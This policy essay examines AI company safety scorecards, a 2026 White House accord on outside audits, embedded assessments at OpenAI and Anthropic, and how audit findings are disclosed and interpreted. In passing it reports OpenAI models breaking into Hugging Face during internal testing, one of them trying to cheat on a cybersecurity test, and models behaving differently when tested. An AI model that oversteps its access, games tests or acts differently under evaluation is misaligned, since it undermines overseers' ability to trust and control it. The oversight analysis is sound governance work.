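Companies object that scorecards measure disclosure rather than safety. Google DeepMind told TIME in 2025 that the ratings did not "take into account all of Google DeepMind's AI safety efforts". OpenAI responded to the December 2025 index by pointing to the frameworks, evaluations and research it shares, according to The American Bazaar. xAI's reply, apparently automatic, was "Legacy media lies". When Guidelight found few containment plans in 2026, Google again said that the grades missed much of its work, but did not say whether it had an unpublished plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one, Inc. Russia reported. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting models or taking them offline, and had used it.

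The graders acknowledge many of these limits. Stelling and colleagues write that they may underrate a company that works carefully but publishes little, and overrate one that makes detailed promises and ignores them. The Future of Life Institute says it can't always tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses too little, and it has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Guidelight does not claim that a company without a public plan has no plan.

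The graders reply that the public needs these documents anyway. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that a company ought to document publicly, so if a framework scores badly, it probably describes inadequate risk management when read literally. Adler argues that a containment plan has to exist before an emergency and specify who may do what, and when to take a model offline. A company could publish that much without helping an attacker. The graders have good reason to score plans and promises, since outsiders need these to tell whether a company later kept to them, but less reason to treat a score as a measure of how dangerous a company's models are.

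Whether silence should count against a company depends on how many innocent reasons there are for it, as with the missing stickers in English restaurants. One such reason is legal risk. Lily Li, a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia, says a company that makes a very specific public promise and breaks it may face lawsuits for false advertising. TRUSTe got into trouble this way after publishing how often it rechecked websites. SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear.

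A developer must therefore choose between vague promises, which lower its grade, and precise ones, which may bring a fine or a lawsuit. For now, vague promises look less risky for the developer because a bad grade carries no fixed penalty. An auditor with inside access could ease the problem by checking precise internal rules that the company has never published.

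## The 2026 White House accord and the first outside assessments

An assessor working inside a company can check things that scorecards miss, but the public learns the result only if the assessor is allowed to publish it. On 29 September 2026, six AI companies promised the White House that outsiders would assess their safety controls. Their agreement does not cover what the public will learn from these assessments, and the best guide is the terms of the first such reviews, most of them at OpenAI.

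### What the six companies signed

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. President Trump signed it with Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX), OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia. Nearly two dozen executives attended the White House lunch that produced it, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 White House commitments, did not sign.

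Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, and that stop them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
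- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord carries no penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. According to National Law Review, it also leaves open who counts as independent, how auditors should test, and what they should report. Companies have no duty to publish audit reports, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed.

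The accord also lets each company decide what its auditor measures, because the auditor assesses whether controls "are operating as intended" and the company defines what they are intended to do. If Larkfield, the invented developer, rewrote its rule to let the safety team sign a release form up to a month after launch, an auditor would find the control working as intended, although the change defeats its purpose. Wheeler (2026) objects more broadly, in the Brookings Institution's *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, that companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

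### The December deadlines

The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies agreed dates with the government's AI task force, which Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical controls |
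| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance |

The steps come in an odd order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards that the auditor would presumably check. The audit has no deadline, so the board committee may meet to review compliance before it has an audit to read. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to hold that meeting (quoted in CNA, 2026).

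The roadmap is the only one of these five commitments that the companies agreed to announce. If a company fails to hire an auditor by December 31, outsiders may not find out unless the company or the White House tells them. In 2025, by contrast, a missing safety framework was easy to spot. Publishing the auditor's name and the scope of the work would be an easy fix.

### Critics and defenders of the accord

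Trump defended the accord as self-policing and called it "morally binding". He also said that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg wrote that every major American lab's commitment to several layers of audits and reviews was a significant positive step, in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

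National Law Review makes a more substantial case for the accord. Banks, manufacturers and listed companies already combine internal controls, independent testing and board oversight. A duty to have effective controls and let outsiders test them may also last longer than detailed technical rules, which new models could soon make obsolete. The signatories accepted that it may later make sense to write the four layers into law, so the accord could become a draft for legislation. It also marks a change in the administration's position. Eastland reports that officials had distrusted many of the groups best placed to assess AI models because those groups had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slowing AI development.

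The sharpest criticism comes from a former negotiator for CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States for threats to national security. By law, CFIUS's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the negotiator points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" have the four layers, and that a government lawyer would strike out those words because nobody could ever prove that a company had broken them. That is a little too harsh, since the text Trump released also contains the words "each of our companies are committed to doing this" (CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*), though that commitment is only as precise as the four layers.

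Others doubt that a voluntary agreement is enough. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reported that Senator Mark Warner called Trump unserious about the risks of AI. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, that his colleagues had known even then that pledges alone would not be enough and that the federal government would need to act again. Sanger thinks the new accord goes further than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because the companies agreed to embed outside experts in their development work. But the accord's text calls only for an external "auditor or evaluator". Earlier that September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and then OpenAI's Sam Altman had promised, separately from the accord, to give outsiders a place inside their companies.

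It is hard to tell whether the accord has changed what any company does. OpenAI presented the assessments it announced in November as supporting its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But Altman had already promised outside assessors "employee-like access" 17 days before the signing, and Anthropic had let one in that March. Because of this self-selection problem, signatories that had made no such promise before signing will be a better test.

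### Four levels of disclosure

The public may learn a lot from an outside assessment of an AI company, or nothing at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research group GovAI, distinguishes four levels of disclosure for embedded assessments. In these assessments, outsiders get about as much access to a company's systems, staff and documents as its own safety staff have, usually while working in its offices.

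| Level | What the public sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No sign that a review took place | The company faces no public pressure |
| Statement | The company's name, the purpose and the dates | Readers may take the review itself as a good result |
| Summary report | Scope, main findings, access received, limitations and recommendations | Readers can't check the evidence |
| Detailed report | All of this, plus methods, specific findings, evidence and open questions | More work, and more risk of exposing secrets |

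The statement is less informative than certification status because it doesn't show whether the company passed. The summary is the least detailed level of disclosure that shows readers a finding.

Charnock and colleagues assume that the company gets the full findings privately whichever level it chooses. Private findings alone can lead to repairs. During METR's review at Anthropic in March, for example, Anthropic fixed one problem within a day of hearing about it. Publication has to add something beyond that, such as a reason to fix problems that are expensive or embarrassing to deal with.

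### Redaction rights and exit clauses

Two contract terms can turn a higher level into a lower one. One is a redaction right, which lets the company remove material before publication. Charnock and colleagues want this right to be narrow and cite limits that Amodei proposed. The company could remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable. The assessor would keep the final say over the text and would tell readers whether any redaction affected the conclusions.

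An exit clause lets the company block publication of the findings altogether. The public would then get a statement of the review's purpose and dates instead of a detailed report. Charnock and colleagues think such a clause may persuade more companies to take part, but it also lets them suppress bad results.

How much an exit clause conceals depends on how often companies use it for innocent reasons. In an invented example, five of 20 reviews find a serious fault, and companies block four of those five reports. They also block three of the 15 harmless ones to protect trade secrets. The chance that a blocked report contains a serious fault is then four in seven, or 57 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for a review picked at random. But if companies block 12 of the 15 harmless reports, the chance falls to four in 16, or 25 per cent, and readers learn nothing from the blocking. This difficulty,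 which diners in England also face with missing hygiene stickers, means that a company with something to hide benefits when other companies routinely claim confidentiality.

A broad redaction right can work like an exit clause. In one review at OpenAI, described below, the company could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms. If OpenAI had used this right in full, the public would have seen little more than that description.

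### What assessors have been able to publish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic. It included the findings in a wider report on the risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The four companies supplied non-public information and let METR publish without their approval. METR left out some supporting context and noted in the report that it had not marked every omission.

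METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, carried out two reviews at OpenAI that summer, with very different published results. One investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. It was planned for two days but took six, because OpenAI agreed to two more visits so that the assessors could clear up questions about drafts of their report. They published a detailed account of their methods, their evidence and the limits on their access, and explained how much the redactions matter.

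The other review, from 21 July to 11 August, looked at how OpenAI monitors its AI agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Unlike in some earlier reviews, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions, although they said they expected more openness in future. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems that affected its production safeguards, but the assessors said they had not verified this.

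Because the terms of the two reviews differed, the same assessors published a detailed report on one and a summary of the other, at the same company and in the same summer. There may have been a good reason for the difference, since the Hugging Face break-in was already public and details of a monitoring system in daily use could help an attacker. But the summary's readers are less able to judge that for themselves if the assessors can't discuss what is missing.

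On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR again, along with Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as assessors for a new set of reviews. The publication terms for Apollo and Transluce are better in this respect.

Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, is sending six people for four months. It will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even evidence behind a conclusion, but not because a finding is unfavourable. In return, Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal and calls it "meta-transparency".

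Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception in its models. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, keeps editorial control, and will publish which of its requests for access OpenAI approved or declined. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can tell readers if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. The safety committee of OpenAI's board gets the unredacted findings.

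But Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public will therefore learn least about the kind of model that caused the most alarm, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing. The board committee will receive more information, but this will help only if its members act on it.

Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish what it learns along the way. METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR's own proposal, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

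| Review | What the public gets | Level |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Findings within a wider report, with some context left out | Detailed |
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face break-in | Methods, evidence, limits, and the effect of redactions | Detailed |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | A broad summary of a 61-page report | Summary |
| Apollo at OpenAI (under way) | Two reports promised | Detailed, if the evidence survives redaction |
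| Transluce at OpenAI (under way) | One report promised, on released models only | Detailed for those models, a statement at most for the others |
| Goodfire at OpenAI (under way) | Lessons and findings as the work goes on | Not fixed |

### Conversations with staff

Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule guards against employees being mistaken or discussing matters outside the review. But an employee's remark is most valuable when it contradicts the company's official account, which is also when the company has the least reason to attest to it.

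Employees may also withhold or alter what they tell reviewers for psychological, organisational and legal reasons, according to a 2025 paper by Homewood and colleagues that Charnock and colleagues cite. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. An employee with concerns therefore couldn't discuss them with Apollo without OpenAI's knowledge.

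Three safety researchers recently fired by OpenAI, who had worked closely on the Hugging Face review, said that these arrangements make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. The blogger thezvi quotes them at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He agrees that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise of employee-like access, but he is glad the assessments are happening and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners.

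His other criticism, which bears more directly on voluntary commitments, is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and promises. Apollo tests claims about how models behave, for example that they have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use, and Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's tests. This work is valuable, but most of it is assessment rather than audit. A report could find that OpenAI's models behave well without revealing that the company had skipped a test it had promised to run.

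OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila responded to the critics by saying that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. OpenAI also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved. Transluce expects broader access in a second assessment in early 2027. The terms of that assessment will show whether OpenAI meant the pilots as a first step.

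### Security, trade secrets and lawsuits

Companies give three main reasons for limiting what assessors publish, and each justifies a different kind of limit.

Security justifies delaying publication while the company repairs a weakness. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI proposed that September included time to fix findings before publication. The American rule for audit firms is similar, but it keeps a repaired fault secret permanently. An AI company's need for secrecy will often end once the repair works, so a security redaction should usually have an expiry date.

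Trade secrets stay sensitive for longer, but they cover less material. Assessors inside a company may see training methods that are valuable to its competitors, sometimes by accident, and The Straits Times reports that AI companies fear assessors could take such information to rivals. Much of this risk comes from what assessors carry out of the building. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood worked under escort on devices that never left the premises. Temporarily barring assessors from joining a competitor would also help. None of these precautions requires a shorter report, as long as the report leaves out how the training works.

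Legal exposure is the hardest reason to contain. Charnock and colleagues warn that once a company has shared board minutes, incident reports and similar documents with assessors, courts may be able to compel their disclosure. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state's attorney general said were dozens of other incidents, ITPro reported. A company facing such a lawsuit has good reason to fear a report listing its failures.

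Yet an accurate finding that a company broke a public promise creates legal exposure. If a company can redact whatever might be used in a lawsuit, it can redact the findings that matter most for enforcing its commitments. Amodei's wording avoids most of this problem, because "legally privileged" normally means confidential communications with lawyers, a much smaller category than anything that might be used in a lawsuit. An agreement can also protect the assessors by committing the company not to sue them for good-faith work, and can give the company notice if a court demands their papers so that it can ask for confidential treatment.

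### The case for detailed reports every quarter

Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors work inside companies continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. Each report would cover the assessment's scope, findings, evidence and uncertainties, and list any recommendations the company has not yet carried out. The company would publish a response, with a timetable for the recommendations it accepts and reasons for declining the others, and then report on its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board.

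Three months is also the default interval at which California's SB 53 requires developers to report their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. If outside assessors reported on the same schedule, readers could compare their accounts with the company's.

The schedule has drawbacks. A detailed report takes longer to write and to check for secrets, and arguments over redactions could delay it past the quarter. Skilled assessors are scarce. A company can refuse terms it finds too demanding, because nothing obliges it to host assessors. Charnock and colleagues accept that detailed reporting may make companies less willing to volunteer, but still prefer it.

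They are probably right about content, but the frequency matters less than the list of unfinished recommendations. A reader who sees the same item in three successive reports can tell without technical knowledge that the company isn't fixing it. The first pilots show that companies will let outsiders in and that outsiders find useful things, but nobody has yet compared whether published reports lead to more repairs than private ones.

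### How far an auditor's conclusion can be trusted

A long audit report can be based on a superficial audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole company. At AAL-4, they could rule out material deception by the company.

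Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the best of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for advanced AI. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for frontier companies. It would mean more access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at company-level risks. They don't think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet.

Larkfield's first audit compared release forms with launch dates. If Larkfield supplied both, the auditor would have had to trust that the forms were genuine and the list of launches complete. An auditor working at a higher assurance level would pull the test records from Larkfield's own systems and ask staff when they had signed. Either auditor might publish the same sentence, "three of four forms were on time," so readers need to know the assurance level to judge how reliable that finding is.

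The November assessors at OpenAI seem to fall between the first two levels. They see unreleased models, internal records and some staff, which is more than outsiders usually get. But each covers a narrow area, and OpenAI decides on requests for more access. Their separate assessments don't amount to a review of the whole company, especially if nobody is responsible for the gaps between them.

Audit results also go out of date. The summary METR and Redwood published in October described OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. Brundage and colleagues want every conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to lapse automatically when those conditions are no longer met. They also want a standard report structure, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and an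 oversight body for auditors like the one for American audit firms.

Brundage's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce and the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate, all of which could gain if these proposals increase demand for outside assessment. The proposals may still be right, and they would have been hard to write without experience of such work. But this conflict of interest is a reason to give weight to the call for an overseer, which would constrain the auditors themselves.

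### The Illinois law

Illinois has gone further than the accord by making outside audits compulsory, so companies can't opt out after an unfavorable one. SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

The law also gives the auditor something to check. Charnock and colleagues quote a provision that requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against those risks. Another provision requires these developers to "annually retain a third party" to audit their compliance with that section of the law. The developer still hires the auditor and writes the framework, so a vague framework could leave the auditor with little to test.

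The Illinois law differs less clearly from the accord on publication. The provisions that Charnock and colleagues quote require a developer to publish its framework but don't mention publishing the auditor's report. Unless another part of the law requires that, people in Illinois could read a company's promises and know that an auditor had checked, without learning what the auditor found.

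## Who can read AI audit results and who can act on them

When a law or voluntary scheme makes an AI auditor's findings public, the findings need to reach people who can understand them and people who have influence over the developer. These are often different people. For example, a specialist in model testing may understand the whole report but not be a customer, while a bank that spends millions with the developer may check only that the developer has a certificate.

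### What people make of an AI label

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports a study in which 302 people, chosen to match the Swiss census, rated their trust in imaginary AI systems before and after learning that each had earned a label. The label was a real Swiss certificate for digital services, based on 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. On a 100-point scale, average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis, and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones such as music recommendations.

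People's understanding of the label lagged behind their trust in it. In separate interviews, 11 of 12 people roughly understood what the security criteria covered, but only two did so for "fair user interaction". The label did not show how often a system was right, and some interviewees worried that it could encourage "blind trust".

People who rate the same system with and without a label can guess that the label is supposed to change their answer. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided this by randomly choosing who saw a label. In the largest of their three experiments, with 846 people in a sample designed to represent the UK, the label raised trust by about 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. In another experiment, a label that listed the principles behind it raised trust more than a plain one.

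Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024) found in *In seal we trust?* that seals generally made no difference to trust, except among participants who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This may matter for AI audits, because when Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49 per cent of answers named the government, 37 per cent a non-profit and 5 per cent a company. Under both the White House accord and the Illinois law, the developer hires its own auditor.

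How people interpret a missing label seems to depend on whether anyone points it out. Pfeuffer (2025), in *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, asked 102 people about smart fridges and voice assistants, with and without a three-level label for data security. Without a label, they trusted a product about as much as one with the middle rating. The unravelling argument only works if they assume an unlabelled product is much worse than that. De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing one labelled system made people trust an unlabelled one less, but they had told participants that the second system had not received a certificate. A public list of developers that have declined an audit could point out missing audits in the same way.

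All these experiments used fictional products and measured what people said. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, a 2026 experiment, is closer to real use. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to flatter them. Warnings about the flattery slightly lowered their trust and their wish to return, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far the chatbot's advice swayed them. Audit results aimed at the general public may likewise change people's opinions of a developer more than their use of its products.

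### Why certifiers reveal so little

This is partly because of what certifiers choose to publish. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, analysed a monopoly certifier that can choose how much of what it learns to disclose. Under a range of conditions, the certifier profits most by revealing only whether a product meets a minimal standard, and it can still keep a large share of the gains from trade.

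A hypothetical market shows why. Products are worth anything from $0 to $100, spread evenly, and only the seller knows what its product is worth. If the certifier publishes exact values, its most profitable fee is $25. The half of sellers with the better products pay, so it earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market. If it certifies everyone who pays and reveals nothing else, buyers value a certified product at the average, $50. They also assume that a product without a certificate is worthless, so every seller will pay up to $50. The certifier can then earn four times as much without telling buyers anything about the quality of individual products.

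This works only if buyers are suspicious of products without a certificate. If they gave uncertified products the benefit of the doubt, as Pfeuffer's participants did, and valued them at $50, the empty certificate would be worth nothing. The certifier would then need a real standard, and in this example it would do best by certifying only the better half of the products.

Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure, since good sellers gain from a certifier that reveals their quality. This is less reassuring for AI because a weak developer would prefer the certifier that discloses the least. TRUSTe and BBBOnLine competed for years, and both kept offering seals without publishing findings.

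Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014), in *Coarse Grades*, find that even a certifier that wants only to inform the public should withhold some information if certification is voluntary and costs the company something. Exact scores discourage middling companies from seeking certification, whereas under a pass/fail grade a company that barely passes gets the same result as better ones.

Suppose that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and that certification costs a company the equivalent of 40 points. With exact scores, a company of quality 70 stays out, because joining would leave it with 30 after the cost. Outsiders will assume it is worth 40, the average of the companies that don't join. With a pass mark of 50, the same company joins, because outsiders will then value it at 75, the average of those that pass. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's formulas give these results:

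| What the certifier publishes | Who joins | Typical error in the public's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Exact scores | Top 20% | 21 points |
| Pass or fail, with a pass mark of 50 | Top 50% | 14 points |
| A pass from 40, and exact scores from 80 | Top 60% | 10 points |

If certification cost only 10 points, 80 per cent of companies would accept exact scores, the typical error would fall to 3 points, and pass-or-fail results would be much worse than exact scores. Real schemes fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary environmental labels that Harbaugh and Rasmusen could classify, only five gave exact or finely graded results, while all five compulsory ones did. They did not test this fit formally, and the pattern may instead arise because governments make labels compulsory where quality is easy to measure.

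A voluntary scheme for AI developers therefore has a good reason to publish a grade instead of a score, especially since there are so few developers that losing one would leave a large gap. However, the theory treats a company's quality as fixed. A pass mark gives developers that have already passed no reason to improve, and the public learns least about the companies near the mark, which are probably the ones it most needs to know about. The case for coarse grades also disappears when audits are compulsory, as in Illinois, because nobody has to be persuaded to join.

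### One audit reported in three ways

Suppose a second audit of Larkfield covers July to December. The auditor checks 20 public commitments and finds that Larkfield kept 17. Two of the failures are clerical: a late incident log and an out-of-date contact list. The third is serious. For one of five launches, the safety team ran its cyberattack test before the model's final round of training and never tested the version that went on sale.

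The scheme gives a certificate to any developer that keeps at least 16 commitments. It could also publish the auditor's full report or a grade, with an A for keeping 18 or more commitments and a B for 16 or 17.

| Reader | What the certificate shows | What the B shows | What the full report shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | An outsider checked something, and Larkfield passed | Larkfield did worse than a rival with an A | Little without help, and the late log may look as bad as the missed test |
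| Journalist | Whether the certificate is current, and which rivals lack one | Larkfield broke some promises, so there is a question to ask | Larkfield sold a model that its team had not tested in its final form |
| Specialist | Larkfield broke four promises at most | Larkfield broke three or four | Whether the last round of training could have made the model more dangerous |

The specialist can learn something from the certificate and the grade only if the scheme publishes its marking rules. Even then, Larkfield has the same B as a rival with three late logs. A grade would be more useful if certain failures, such as selling an untested model, ruled out a B whatever the total score.

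Few members of the public will read a full audit report, but they can still benefit from its publication. Specialists can explain why a missed test matters, and journalists can report that explanation to the audited company's customers. A certificate alone doesn't give them the details they need to do this. The best arrangement is probably to publish a one-page summary for most readers, along with the full report for those who want to check the summary.

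### What a reader needs to interpret a result

Even the full report can mislead if it lacks certain details. Each row of this table removes one from Larkfield's.

| Detail | In Larkfield's report | The mistake a reader could make without it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The team must test the version that goes on sale | Thinking that a test of any version would do |
| Scope | Five customer launches, and no in-house models | Assuming that the audit covered Larkfield's most capable model |
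| Date and expiry | July to December, lapsing after a year or when Larkfield changes its testing | Relying on the result for a model launched since |
| Access | The auditor read test records but could not run the models | Taking a check of the records for a check of the tests |
| Rivals' results | Two rivals, checked against the same 20 commitments | Praising or condemning 17 out of 20 without knowing what is normal |
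| Effect of redactions | Larkfield removed the test's pass mark, so readers can't judge how strict it was | Assuming that nothing important is missing |
| Company response | Larkfield has tested the final version, and by March its software will block untested ones | Believing that the fault is still open |

Comparable results for rival developers are the hardest to supply, because developers now write their own commitments. A developer that promises to test every version will sometimes fail to do so, and can look worse than one that promised little and kept its word. If a scheme can't give all developers the same commitments, it should at least publish each developer's commitments beside its results, so that readers can compare both.

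Outsiders depend heavily on what companies let them see. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) point out in *Don't Trust the Process* that developers under competitive pressure may be tempted to overstate their performance or their commitment to responsible practice. Outsiders' limited access makes it easier for developers to do so.

With all seven details, a reader can judge whether Larkfield kept its promises. How dangerous its models are is harder to judge, because the science of testing them is immature. Testers who fail to get dangerous help from a model have shown only that they could not do it with the time and tools they had, and a more skilled attacker might succeed. A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. High scores can mislead too, because a model may cheat, as the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was trying to do on a cybersecurity test. For now,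 an auditor can be much more confident that a developer ran the test it promised than that a model which passed is safe.

### Companies that harm strangers lose little reputation

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues that independent certification can give buyers, regulators and investors a signal they can act on. Research on polluters suggests that many in these groups won't act unless the harm or its cost affects them.

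*The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) measured how much a company's shares fell when the press reported that it had broken environmental law, and compared that loss with the cost of fines, damages and clean-up. Any loss beyond those costs would be the reputational penalty. For example, if a company's value falls by $50 million and these costs come to $20 million, investors expect it to lose another $30 million in other ways, such as through lower sales.

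The 2005 study found almost no loss in share value beyond the legal penalties. Its sample, according to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, was 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148. An earlier version, *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999), found that in 283 cases shares fell by an average of 1.58 per cent, after allowing for the wider market, when the press first reported an allegation. The average fine or damage award was $9.4 million, and the average clean-up or compliance cost was $60 million. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the 2005 analysis and confirmed it, and also found no significant reputational penalty in more recent cases.

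Companies that cheat their customers fare very differently. The 1999 paper cites earlier work by Karpoff and Lott in which lost reputation made up more than 90 per cent of what companies lost for defrauding private parties. This is because a cheated customer can stop buying. If an electroplating company dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer, its customers' metal parts are as good as before, and the people who suffer are fishermen downstream who were never its customers.

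AI developers can cause harms that a customer can avoid by switching supplier and harms that it can't. Suppose one audit finds that Larkfield's model leaks business customers' documents, and another finds that it helps attackers break into hospital networks. A bank that uses the model has an obvious reason to leave over the leak, but much less reason to leave over the hospitals. Even if the bank fears that attackers will use the model against its own network, switching won't protect it, because the attackers can still use the model. The worst harms that developers have promised to prevent, such as help with biological weapons, are mostly of the second kind.

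Karpoff and colleagues' result is an average, so customers may sometimes care about harm to strangers. The companies that stopped buying from IOI had not lost any peat forest themselves, but they had published promises about their suppliers, and campaigners held them to those promises. Investors have also marked down companies for missing a United Nations Global Compact report, although there is no fine for missing one. Harm to strangers can damage a company's reputation, but usually only after someone has linked that harm to a party the company depends on.

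### One press release and 210 inspections

The strongest evidence that publicity can discipline companies comes from American workplaces. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers it had fined $40,000 or more ($45,000 in some regions). *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) uses this cut-off as a natural experiment. An employer fined $39,000 and one fined $41,000 have probably behaved about equally badly, but OSHA usually publicised only the second. If workplaces near the two employers later differed, the publicity is therefore the likely cause.

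Johnson found that after an OSHA press release about one workplace, others in the same industry within about three miles had 73 per cent fewer violations, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), an American Economic Association summary of the research. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. Injuries also fell. In slides from a 2022 talk, Johnson adds that the effect reached workplaces up to 50 kilometres away and was larger where local newspapers were strong.

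The improvement was also much larger where unions were strong. According to the Association's summary, there was none where they were weak. Johnson concludes that employers were trying to avoid costly responses from workers, who could use the publicity to make demands. This fits the research on polluters better than it first appears to, because the people at risk in an unsafe factory work for the company and can penalize it directly.

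The case is limited evidence about voluntary audits for two reasons. Every press release announced a fine, so other employers may have reacted partly to the reminder that OSHA could fine them too. Those employers also had thousands of peers in the news to learn from, whereas there are only a few large AI developers. But the finding that publicity worked mostly through companies it did not name is encouraging. If a published finding about Larkfield makes a rival check which version of its own model it has tested, the scheme has done some good even if Larkfield loses no customers.

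### Who has a hold over an AI developer

Business customers have the most direct leverage over AI developers because they can take their money elsewhere. Customers in other industries have used this leverage. Ford and General Motors required their main suppliers to get ISO 14001 certificates, and chemical manufacturers used inspection reports to choose their distributors. The reports AI customers can read today, such as SOC 2 reports and AIUC-1 test results, mostly cover risks to the customers themselves. A government is an unusual customer because it is also responsible for other people the AI could harm. If it bought only from developers with no safety findings left unfixed past their deadline, a developer that broke a promise about cyberattacks would lose sales even if the government's own documents were safe.

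Insurers can also charge a developer for the risk that its models harm other people. An insurer that covers Larkfield's liability pays when a hospital wins a claim against Larkfield, so it has a reason to read the audit and raise the premium if the results are bad. AIUC has gone some way towards this by insuring companies that it certifies. This works only if the hospital can trace the attack to Larkfield's model and win in court.

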